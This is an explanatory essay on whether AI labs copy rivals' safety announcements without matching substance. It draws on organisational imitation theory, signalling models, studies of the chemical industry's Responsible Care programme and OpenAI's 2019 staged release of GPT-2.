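# Do rival AI labs copy each other's safety claims without the substance?

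## How to tell a copied safety claim from a real safety measure

AI labs, the companies that train large AI models, usually want as many people as possible to use what they build. Since 2019, however, some have occasionally kept a new model to themselves or let only vetted users work with it, citing the model's danger. These announcements draw a lot of attention, and rival labs have often made similar ones soon afterwards. Observers disagree about whether the rivals copy only the words, copy the safety measures too, or act for reasons of their own.

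One lab might announce that it will not release its new model because the model is too good at finding flaws in software. A week later, a second lab might say that its own model is also too dangerous to release. The second lab may want similar publicity, or the first announcement may have prompted it to test its model again, with worrying results. The two models may also have reached the same ability in the same month, or a government may have asked both labs for the same thing. Or the second lab may have settled its plan before the first announcement, and the timing is a coincidence. During that first week, an outsider would have great trouble telling which explanation is right.

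A *safety framing* presents a decision about a model, such as a decision not to release it, as a response to danger. *Substance* is whatever supports the framing: evidence of the danger, safeguards, a sacrifice by the lab, or checks by outsiders. The *first mover* is the first lab to make a particular kind of safety announcement, and a *follower* is a lab that later makes a similar one. *Hollow copying* happens when a follower adopts the framing without comparable substance. A *common cause*, such as equal capability, a law or a government request, leads two labs to act alike without copying.

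Hollow copying is a narrower charge than *safetywashing* because it requires a rival to copy. A lab safetywashes when it presents its work or conduct as improving safety when it doesn't. The word is modelled on greenwashing, the use of misleading environmental claims, which researchers have measured in older industries. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to improvements in capability presented as advances in safety. The paper compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks (standard tests) correlate strongly and positively with general ability and with the computing power used in training, so a lab could present a model that is merely bigger as safer.

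### Why one firm follows another

Firms copy each other in every industry. In *Why Do Firms Imitate Each Other?*, Lieberman and Asaba (2006) divide the many explanations into two groups. In theories based on information, a firm copies another because it thinks the other knows something it doesn't. In theories based on rivalry, a firm copies a competitor to keep up with it or to reduce the competition between them.

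An AI lab that treats a rival's announcement as information has a reason to look for the same danger in its own model and to build safeguards if it finds it. If the lab is instead worried about its standing, it only needs to keep customers, recruits and officials from thinking it is less careful or less capable than its rival, and a matching announcement may be enough for that.

The two motives are hard to distinguish even with good data. *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* tried to do so by studying new soft drinks in Japan, where drinks makers bunch their launches together and duplicate each other's product lines far more than American ones do. In some theories, firms with similar resources match each other to limit rivalry or risk. In others, they copy to save the cost of finding out for themselves what sells. The results supported both explanations, so a single week of AI announcements is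 not much evidence, by itself, of which motive is behind them.

The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, describe three processes that make organisations in a field grow alike: coercive, mimetic and normative. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, review later work on these ideas. Coercive pressure comes from whoever has power over the organisation, typically the state, but also a large customer that will buy only from suppliers with a certain certificate. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. When firms are unsure what the right practice is, they imitate peers that look successful or influential. Normative pressure comes from a shared sense of what is proper, and professions often spread it because their members had similar training.

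Legal pressure, imitation under uncertainty, and shared training all plausibly act on AI labs. A law that requires labs to publish safety plans is coercive. Uncertainty about what a new model can do gives labs a strong reason to imitate each other. Shared training matters because the field is small and its senior people know each other. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was vice president of research at OpenAI and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 there before leaving with colleagues to found Anthropic. Two labs whose leaders formed their views of danger at the same company might withhold similar models without copying each other. But hiring from other firms can also lead to copying. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a study of an elite bank that imitated both highly prestigious firms and the firms from which it had hired its executives.

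One review found that, even after three decades of research, it was difficult to judge how well the evidence supports the theory that organisations copy each other, because researchers had never agreed on what has to become similar. In a study of British public bodies, Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge measured both compliance with outside pressure and convergence on a common practice. They found a great deal of compliance but much less convergence. The same could easily happen with AI labs, whose published policies may resemble each other more than their daily work does.

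### Policies that float free of practice

That gap is called *decoupling*, which means that an organisation formally adopts a policy but leaves its actual practice unchanged. Meyer and Rowan (1977) developed the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations* to explain why so many organisations look alike on paper. They argue, roughly, that an organisation needs society to see it as legitimate, so it sets up the offices, programmes and procedures that people expect. Some of these get in the way of the work. Dropping them would make the organisation seem less legitimate, and following them to the letter would make it less efficient, so it keeps them for show and does the work in whatever way is practical. As a result, organisations in the same industry have similar formal structures but quite different practices.

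Outsiders can look for signs of decoupling. Meyer and Rowan list vague goals, missing data on results, and inspection that is either absent or a ritual. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," they write, meaning that the institution is described by what it does, not by how well it works. The equivalent in AI would be a lab that reports how many experts tested a model but not what they found.

They expect this pattern especially where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Customers can taste a bakery's bread, so they don't need a ceremony to reassure them that it is good. Schools and research departments are harder to judge, and so, surely, is the safety of an AI model, because a lab cannot show anyone a catastrophe that its precautions prevented.

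Decoupling isn't necessarily fraudulent or permanent. Meyer and Rowan insist that the good faith people show in such organisations need not be fraudulent, because staff often commit themselves to making things work behind the façade. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite research by Edelman on American equal-employment laws, which led organisations to change their formal structure and later their practice, although the organisations had a large say in what counted as compliance. A policy that is empty when announced may therefore gain substance later, so a fair judgement has to look at more than the first month.

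### When an announcement carries information

Signalling theory is the standard tool for judging how much to learn from a lab's statement that its model is dangerous and that it is holding the model back. The theory begins with Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which an employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be and looks at education instead. Spence's central point is that employers can use education to tell good applicants from bad ones only if getting it takes the good ones less money, time or effort. If it takes everyone the same amount, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing.

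In Spence's own example, workers in one group are worth 1 to the employer and workers in the other are worth 2. An amount of education L costs a worker in the first group L and a worker in the second group half of L. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has L and 1 to everybody else, so getting the education raises a worker's pay by 1. The first group won't get it if L is more than 1, and the second group will if L is less than 2. If L is between 1 and 2, the employer can tell the groups apart perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. Economists call such an act a *costly signal*, and it is informative because those who lack the quality would find it too expensive.

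People often apply the idea to AI too loosely, assuming that a lab that gave up revenue must be serious. An example with invented numbers shows the problem. One lab has a finished model that is dangerous and would sell well. Another has an unfinished model that it could not sell yet anyway. Each can announce that it is withholding a model too dangerous to release, and the attention is worth 10 to either lab.

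| Illustrative values | Lab with a dangerous, saleable model | Lab with an unfinished model |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the attention | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of withholding | 6 | 1 |
| Net gain from announcing | 4 | 9 |
| Cost of an outside test | 1 | 12 |
| Net gain from announcing with a test | 3 | −3 |

Without a test, both labs gain by announcing, and the weaker one gains more. Spence's condition requires a signal to cost less for the lab whose claim is true, but here holding back costs the lab with the real danger 6 and the lab with nothing to release only 1. An onlooker who could see those costs could tell the labs apart, but they are mostly lost sales, which only the lab itself can estimate.

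Suppose customers and reporters ignore any such announcement unless outsiders have tested the model. The test is a burden of 1 for the first lab. The second lab would have to rush its model to the ability it claimed or let the testers report that the ability is missing, a burden the table puts at 12. The first lab still gains 3, but the second would lose 3, so it keeps quiet. This works as long as the attention is worth more than 7, the first lab's total burden, and less than 13, the second's. At 15, even the second lab would find the rush worthwhile, so more press attention makes a given test less reliable.

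Such a test still distinguishes labs only by what their models can do. Withholding a model can signal both care and capability, which are easy to confuse. A lab that fears the harm its model might cause sees itself as giving up less by withholding it than an unconcerned lab would, so withholding can be a signal of care in Spence's sense. But withholding also suggests to investors that the lab has built something extraordinary, and an outside test that confirms the model is dangerous also confirms that it is capable.

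Reputation can help keep AI labs' warnings honest, because the leading labs are few and make announcements often. The job seekers Spence wrote about are numerous and enter the market too seldom to build a reputation for honest signals, so employers have to rely on the cost of the signal instead. If a lab describes a model as terrifying and it turns out to be ordinary, the lab's next warning may be worth much less than 10, provided that somebody checks and people remember.

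### Race to the top, or advertising

Anthropic has the most developed argument that copying among labs is good. The company values listed in its *Making AI systems you can rely on* include the aim to "ignite a race to the top on safety", in which "AI developers must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems". In the same passage, Anthropic calls building trustworthy and secure systems a collective responsibility and adds, "and the market agrees".

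Anthropic explained the mechanism more fully when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which first appeared in September 2023 and ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. The company says it hoped that announcing the policy would encourage other companies to introduce similar ones, and that these would in time become voluntary industry standards or be written into law (Anthropic, 2026). It considers this part a success because, within a few months, "both OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks".

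Labs do seem to have incentives to look safe. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) think that a better reputation for safety probably helps a lab attract the best staff and the most customers, and that it limits the damage if one of the lab's models is involved in a serious incident. They also point out that some safety work makes the product more useful. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers began as a safety technique but also made models more helpful. A rival may adopt a safeguard like that quickly and sincerely without giving anything up.

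The strength of the pull is debatable. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months of Anthropic publishing its scaling policy. That account is too generous, since Meta took 17 months to publish a safety framework, as the essay *Don’t rely on a race to the top* notes. The essay's larger objection is that pressure to be safer does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely. The slowest lab to follow matters more than the average one when a single careless lab could cause the harm.

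Companies can also copy each other in weakening their commitments. In 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), turning some firm commitments into public goals because, it said, one company could not meet the hardest requirements alone. Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, thought it better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place promises that a company will not honour. But in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* they also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

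Some critics take the opposite view, that the warnings themselves are advertising. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, published in the business magazine *Fortune*, Serazio (2026) argues that warnings of extinction can also serve to promote the technology as extraordinarily powerful. Richard Seymour goes further in *Jacobin*'s *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that when insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they mean that "their own work is maximally ...". In comments to the BBC, reported in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Emily Bender of the University of Washington sees a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made the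 charge from inside the industry, speaking of "fear-based marketing".

These critics make different claims. Serazio's could hold even if the warnings are true, since a true warning can also help a company's sales. Bender's is about whether the labs have backed up what they say about their models' power, which evidence can settle case by case. Seymour's is about what the speakers mean, which is much harder to test. A lab's sacrifices are some guide to this, because a lab that issued warnings only to attract investment would have little reason to turn away paying customers for long.

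Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a cynic would call the company's talk of its mission "all marketing". Amodei replied that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI's ChatGPT took off, because it was unsure the model was safe and did not want to start a race. He said the delay had "real commercial consequences". This is the right sort of evidence because it describes a specific delay that cost the company money, but the account of what Anthropic might have earned is its own.

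Copying alone doesn't show whether safety announcements are part of a race to the top or are advertising. If the race to the top works as Anthropic hopes, followers will copy the wording and structure as well as the safeguards, because that is its purpose. If the announcements are advertising, followers will copy them because the advertising worked. The difference lies in what followers do besides making announcements, so it makes sense to ask about copying and substance separately.

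### Six questions

The same six questions apply to every case from GPT-2 onwards. Three concern copying:

1. **Was the follower's step planned before the first mover's?** Dated policies, testing contracts and earlier statements can show this. So can sheer bulk: a long report full of test results, published two days after a rival's announcement, must have been under way before it. A lab may still have brought the announcement forward to catch the wave, which would make the timing a copy and the safeguards its own.

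2. **Did the follower take over wording or structure?** Distinctive terms, the same list of dangers and the same ladder of levels all point to copying, unless both labs drew on an older source. Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and another lab could have had that idea unaided.

3. **Is there a sufficient common cause?** The word "sufficient" matters here. Two labs nearly always have something in common. The cause has to be strong enough to have brought the follower to the same step at about the same time if the first mover had said nothing. A legal deadline would do, and so might two models that score alike on the same test of hacking ability. A general mood of concern would not.

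The other three concern substance, and a first mover has to face them as well:

4. **Did the lab publish evidence of comparable danger?** Test results with a method attached count for more than adjectives. Even an honest lab may have trouble here. Anthropic reports that its capability thresholds, the levels of ability that are supposed to trigger stronger safeguards, proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a confident claim that the risk was low without establishing that it was high.

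5. **What did the lab give up, and for how long?** A finished product that stays off the market for half a year is a real sacrifice. A three-week delay to a model that was not ready is hardly one, and a lab that is short of computing power to serve its customers may even save money by withholding. Safeguards on a model that does go out count here too, if they turn away users or block answers that people would have paid for.

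6. **Did outsiders check?** It matters who chose them, what they could see, and whether they were free to publish a finding that the lab disliked. Boxenbaum and Jonsson note that organisations which decouple will do their best to avoid scrutiny, or at least to control it. A lab that invites inspection and then edits the report belongs somewhere in between.

A lab has copied a safety claim without the substance only if it acted because another lab did so first, and its own measure has much less substance than the first lab's. The first condition fails if an earlier plan or a common cause would explain the step. If a lab copies a measure and matches its substance, that is the "race to the top" that supporters of the idea want. A measure with little substance may still be safetywashing even if it wasn't copied.

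These questions can seldom be answered completely. Labs keep their plans in internal documents, so the question about timing often has no firm answer until someone leaks or testifies. Silence about a danger is also ambiguous, because a lab that has found a new way to break into computers has good reason not to publish the method. The lab can still show the method to outside testers and let them publish their conclusion. If it neither publishes its evidence nor lets anyone else see it, the public has only the lab's word that the danger is real.

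## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and greenwashing research

In 1984 an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By the end of the decade the American chemical industry had adopted Responsible Care, a safety and environmental code that went beyond what the law required. American factories have to report their toxic emissions every year, so researchers could later compare the companies' promises with their actual emissions. These comparisons, along with studies of other voluntary programmes, give some idea of what happens when companies adopt a commitment that nobody enforces.

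### A promise without an enforcer

The chemical companies shared a bad reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990, and that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. Careful companies therefore suffered for the accidents of careless ones. Nash finds that American trade associations have environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government see as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking self-control.

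The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members agreed to follow ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, in areas such as emergency planning and the transport of chemicals. The codes listed procedures to follow and specialists to employ but set no limits on pollution, and each company chose its own targets. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

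Each company graded its own progress once a year. Its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a member that ignored the code, but it had never done so, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limits how far rivals may punish each other.

Supporters thought this could still work, because executives of lagging companies would feel embarrassed in front of their peers and companies would teach each other cheap ways to cut waste. Sceptics expected dirty companies to join to shield themselves from criticism and then make less effort. King and Lenox point out another problem, that a common code can act as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike. Without one, companies would respond to critics in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the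 differences.

### What came out of the plants

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on the size of spill that triggers an emergency response. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so those amounts counted equally. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

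Large companies, well-known companies and companies that concentrated on chemicals joined more often than others. So did companies that polluted more than their peers.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about 0.045 of a standard deviation a year, and it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. But that comparison relies only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox take this result to mean that late entrants did not change their performance much after joining.

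Their comparison of total emissions before and after the programme began is more revealing. From 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. Members kept getting cleaner, but at roughly the same pace as before the programme. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have improved non-members' behaviour more than members', by drawing critics' attention to non-members.

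A weakness of these comparisons is that companies chose whether to join. The programme would look worse than it was if companies that struggled to cut pollution joined to get help, and better than it was if companies that were about to clean up anyway joined to get the credit.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for pressures that lead a company to join the programme without directly affecting the plant under study. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. If local pressure makes Dow clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper or more useful for the whole company, but the pressure doesn't directly affect a Dow plant in Louisiana. If pollution at plants like the one in Louisiana changes when their owners face such pressure elsewhere, membership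 is the likely reason. The method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up the company's other plants.

The study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so membership cancelled out three to four years of progress. The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. The draft used a smaller sample and measured pollution relative to the number of employees. It found no reduction on average, and an increase of 7 to 9 percent in only some versions of the analysis.

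Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents while failing to reduce pollution. A likely reason is that an explosion costs the owner money and makes the news, while a few more pounds of solvent in the air may go unnoticed. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, or 69.3 percent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66, which would still save $180 million a year.

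### Adding auditors

Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry responded to its critics by saying it had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system" and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. Critics had been asking for outside checks for years, and from 2005 the association also required independent auditors to certify each member's management system.

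The checks had little measurable effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

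One explanation is that auditors confirmed that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but certification did not require any particular level of emissions, as Vidovic and colleagues explain in a 2013 draft of the emissions study. The programme may also have had less left to do, because by 2002 laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13 percent in 1988.

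Auditing procedures may still be useful. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, also certifies systems, and the draft describes two careful studies in which certified facilities cut pollution more than uncertified ones. King later argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes have both impartial evaluation and some outside power to discipline members, such as campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

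Nuclear power is the best example of self-regulation and government regulation working together. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees that credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had the backing of a federal regulator. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and the regulator ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

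### Early and late joiners

Research on when companies join voluntary programmes is the most relevant to whether an AI lab is sincere when it follows a rival's announcement. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied the Climate Challenge programme, in which American electric utilities promised the Department of Energy that they would limit their greenhouse gas emissions. The industry wanted to prevent regulation. The department imposed no penalty for missing a target, and companies could leave at any time.

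Of the 132 utilities in the study, 62 joined at an official ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never did. The early joiners had helped negotiate the rules. They tended to be among the largest sellers in their states, to belong to the trade association and to face politicians who favoured environmental laws. They had also spent more on controlling air pollution before the programme began. The late joiners had spent less than both the early joiners and the utilities that never joined.

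Delmas and Montes-Sancho estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or not at all, then used those probabilities to explain its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000. Early joiners cut emissions significantly more than non-participants, but late joiners did not. The programme had no significant effect when both groups were analysed together.

The size of the early joiners' cut is unclear. The paper reports 14.1 percent, but its worked example, a fall from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, is a cut of 70 percent. The estimate for late joiners is also very imprecise because there were only 21 of them, and the data are consistent with anything from a moderate cut to a large increase.

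Still, the reasons to expect less from latecomers are plausible. Staying out became embarrassing. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put the utility Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. Joining without doing much also became safer. In October 1996 the department announced that participants had pledged almost half of the total cuts the United States had promised in 1992, so a newcomer could assume that nobody would miss its contribution. Delmas and Keller (2005) had already found, in *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs*, that late joiners to WasteWise, a federal waste-reduction programme, also failed to follow through.

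Hospitals show a milder version of the pattern. In *Customization or Conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) studied more than 2,700 American hospitals adopting total quality management, a method for improving how an organisation works. Early adopters adapted it to their own needs and became more efficient, while later adopters took the standard version and gained legitimacy. This suggests that close resemblance to an established model is a warning sign, though it isn't quite hollow copying, since a hospital can run a standard programme in earnest.

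The utilities that joined late were already less committed before they signed, so joining late probably didn't itself cause the difference. For AI labs, what a lab was doing before an announcement therefore matters more than the announcement's date.

### Reporting only the good news

Companies can also mislead without saying anything false. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared what companies reported to a voluntary American greenhouse gas registry with their actual emissions. Participants as a group reported reductions although their emissions rose, while non-participants' emissions fell. The reported reductions can still be accurate, because a utility can report the reductions from a new, efficient turbine and leave out an old coal plant that is running longer hours. An AI lab could mislead in the same way by publishing only the tests its model passed.

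The registry's participants tended to be large companies under strong regulatory pressure, which gave them a reason to look good but did not by itself make them honest. Scrutiny may work better, because it makes it harder for a company to look better than it is. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) examined 4,750 public companies based in 45 countries and found that the more environmentally damaging ones were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and global norms.

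Kim and Cheng (2024), in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, find that what poor environmental performers disclose depends partly on its financial materiality, or roughly whether it would matter to investors.

### Separating imitation from shared pressure

None of these studies traces a misleading claim from one company to a rival. A utility that joined late may have copied those that joined early, or it may have reacted a little more slowly to the same campaigners and politicians. To help predict whether a company would join Responsible Care, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger use the share of plants in the same line of business that already belonged, but a high share could reflect either imitation or a common threat of regulation.

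A convincing test of imitation would need an event that pushes one company to make a claim but doesn't directly affect its competitor. Suppose a new state law makes one paint manufacturer advertise its low emissions, and its main competitor has no plants or customers in that state. If the competitor soon advertises low emissions too, and similar companies that don't compete with the first one do not, imitation is the best explanation. Researchers would then have to check the competitor's emissions, because it might have copied the emissions cuts as well as the advertising.

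Events that clear-cut are unlikely among AI labs, which sell to the same customers and deal with the same governments, so most of the evidence has to come from dated documents.

### When an empty promise starts to bind

Equal-employment policies eventually changed what employers did, and other hollow commitments may gain substance too, because critics can hold a company to a public promise. This happened with Responsible Care. Researchers measured the members against their own code, the results were embarrassing, and the association brought in auditors. According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, this evolution is remarkable even if the programme started as an attempt to head off regulation. King says a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme.

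But the improvement, as far as the certification studies show, was in procedure. They found no further drop in emissions or accidents. The programme's spread abroad is similarly ambiguous, because wide adoption is little evidence that the copies worked. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000 and that other industries, including electricity and paper, had modelled programmes on it.

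Some voluntary programmes may have worked from the start. Researchers disagree about 33/50, a government programme of the early 1990s that asked companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals, but several studies, including Innes and Sam (2008), credit it with real reductions. Innes and Sam find that companies cut pollution to get easier treatment from regulators, deter boycotts and forestall new rules. They find no sign that companies were trying to appeal to green customers. If AI labs are similar, their safety announcements could be aimed more at officials than at customers, and critics who call them marketing may have the wrong audience in mind.

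### Predictions for AI labs

If AI labs behave like the companies in these studies, four things should show up in the cases.

1. What a follower did before its rival's announcement should predict how much substance its own measure has. A lab that was already testing for the danger should have evidence and safeguards to show, while a lab that wasn't should offer little beyond the announcement. A lab that starts from nothing and then matches its rival's safeguards would count against this prediction and in favour of a race to the top.

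2. Wording and procedures should spread further than commitments an outsider could measure. Labs should find it easy to adopt each other's risk categories and review boards, and harder to adopt a fixed limit that would stop a release.

3. Labs should take more care over failures that people would notice and trace back to them, as chemical companies did with accidents. Harm that is slow, or spread across many users, should get less attention.

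4. Outside checks should change a lab's conduct mainly when they test the model or the safeguards themselves and somebody can act on a bad result. Confirming that a lab has a safety process should change much less.

The comparison between chemical companies and AI labs is weak in several places. Researchers could compare hundreds of chemical companies, but only a handful of labs build the most capable models, so one unusual lab can distort any pattern. Having few firms may also help self-regulation, since each has more to lose from a disaster that discredits the whole industry. King and Lenox list the small number of operators among the ways nuclear power differed from chemicals.

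Speed also complicates the comparison. The late joiners in Climate Challenge signed up between several months and more than three years after the ceremony, whereas an AI lab can follow a rival within days, so a lab that is a week behind isn't a latecomer in the same sense. A model may also be obsolete before anyone can tell whether its safeguards worked.

Harm from AI is also much harder to measure. The chemical studies depended on a law that made thousands of plants report the same substances every year, and researchers still disagreed about how to adjust for a plant's size and output. There is no comparable yearly count of the harm AI models cause, let alone the harm a lab prevents by withholding a model.

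The incentives also differ. Chemical companies adopted Responsible Care because the public already thought their products were dangerous, and they had nothing to gain from encouraging that belief. An AI lab's warning, however, can also serve as advertising.

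## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and how other developers responded, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given a sentence or two, GPT-2 could continue in the same style for a page or more. OpenAI showcased a news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was more than ten times the size of its predecessor. OpenAI published a technical paper and a version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the full model, the training text and the training code.

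In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it was withholding the full GPT-2 model because people might use such models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It called the decision an experiment and admitted, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI knew that other researchers could build the same model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss what researchers should publish.

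The press summarized OpenAI's post with the phrase "too dangerous to release," which does not appear in it, and left out OpenAI's doubts. In August, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) still described a model "so good at generating fake news" that OpenAI had decided not to release it.

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It first called the approach a *staged release* in May, meaning that it would publish increasingly large versions and watch how people used each one. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November.

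### How strong the evidence was

OpenAI's evidence in February for the risk of misuse was thin. It listed four possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam. It published hand-picked samples and said that the model wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. The samples and this estimate suggested that GPT-2 was fluent, but OpenAI had not measured whether readers believed what it wrote.

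GPT-2 was also only a small advance by some measures. Its perplexity, which measures how unsure a model is about the next word, was 17.48 on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, against a previous best of 18.3. One researcher joked on Twitter that the score was 0.8 lower, "So it's dangerous now." The joke is a little unfair, because GPT-2 stood out for writing coherent pages of text, which perplexity doesn't directly measure.

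OpenAI's *GPT-2 6 month follow up*, published in August, provided better evidence. It reported that Cornell University researchers had found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist presumably would, so the result applies to the model working with a human editor.

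In the same post, OpenAI was pessimistic about detection. Software could tell machine-written text from human text with an accuracy in the low to mid 90 percent range, and OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9 percent or more. The difference matters because most text online is human-written. If a website receives a million human-written posts a day, a detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of them will flag 50,000, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1 percent.

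OpenAI was less worried in its final report, in November. The wave of machine-written disinformation it had feared had not yet appeared on public platforms, even though a model roughly as strong as the full GPT-2 had been available for anyone to download for about eleven weeks. This is some evidence that the danger was smaller than OpenAI had feared, but eleven weeks is not much time for a campaign to develop and be noticed.

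Jack Clark led OpenAI's policy team in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Clark looks back on the staged release and compares it to a bet on the financial markets, where a trader can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison adds that by 2024 anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for around $20.

### Why OpenAI held the model back

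*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation based on 42 interviews with AI researchers and others in the field, is the best source on motives. A senior OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron remembered people saying, while the model was still in training, that OpenAI shouldn't release it before the US elections of November 2018. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used the model to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and was alarmed by how good the output had become. So people inside OpenAI were genuinely worried about the model before the publicity began.

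Cameron also called the decision "a symbolic thing". OpenAI expected much more dangerous models within a few years and wanted the field to practise withholding models before then, even if the first attempt looked silly.

OpenAI was also watching Google, whose researchers had published a post about a related model in January 2019. The post listed writing long, realistic articles among the model's exciting uses. Cameron expected Google to release such models in the ordinary way and concluded, "We should try and frame this." OpenAI moved first, and it chose its timing partly to get its account of the danger out before a rival presented the same ability as good news.

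### Developers that held back

Several groups built similar models within months.

| Developer and model | Date in 2019 | Largest model, in parameters | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI, Grover | Late May | 1.5 billion | Smaller models, training code and detectors; the largest model in September |
| Connor Leahy, GPT-2 replication | 6 June | 1.5 billion | Code and smaller models |
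| NVIDIA, Megatron-LM | August | 8.3 billion | Training code |
| Brown University students, OpenGPT-2 | 22 August | 1.5 billion | The full model |
| Salesforce, CTRL | September | 1.63 billion | The full model |

Two smaller companies openly followed OpenAI. Hugging Face, which was then building a chatbot, announced in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff told Shevlane that going first would have been unfair, given how much the company had borrowed from GPT-2. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a version of its model about as large as the biggest GPT-2 then public. It thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news, but said it was following OpenAI's lead out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question. AI21 therefore adopted the safety measure while rejecting the safety claim, which is the opposite of copying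 a claim without its substance.

Grover, a model from the University of Washington and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, used GPT-2's design but specialised in fake news. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) thank OpenAI for drawing attention to the danger, which they also measured. Readers rated the trustworthiness of human-written propaganda at 2.19 out of 3 and Grover's rewritten versions at 2.42.

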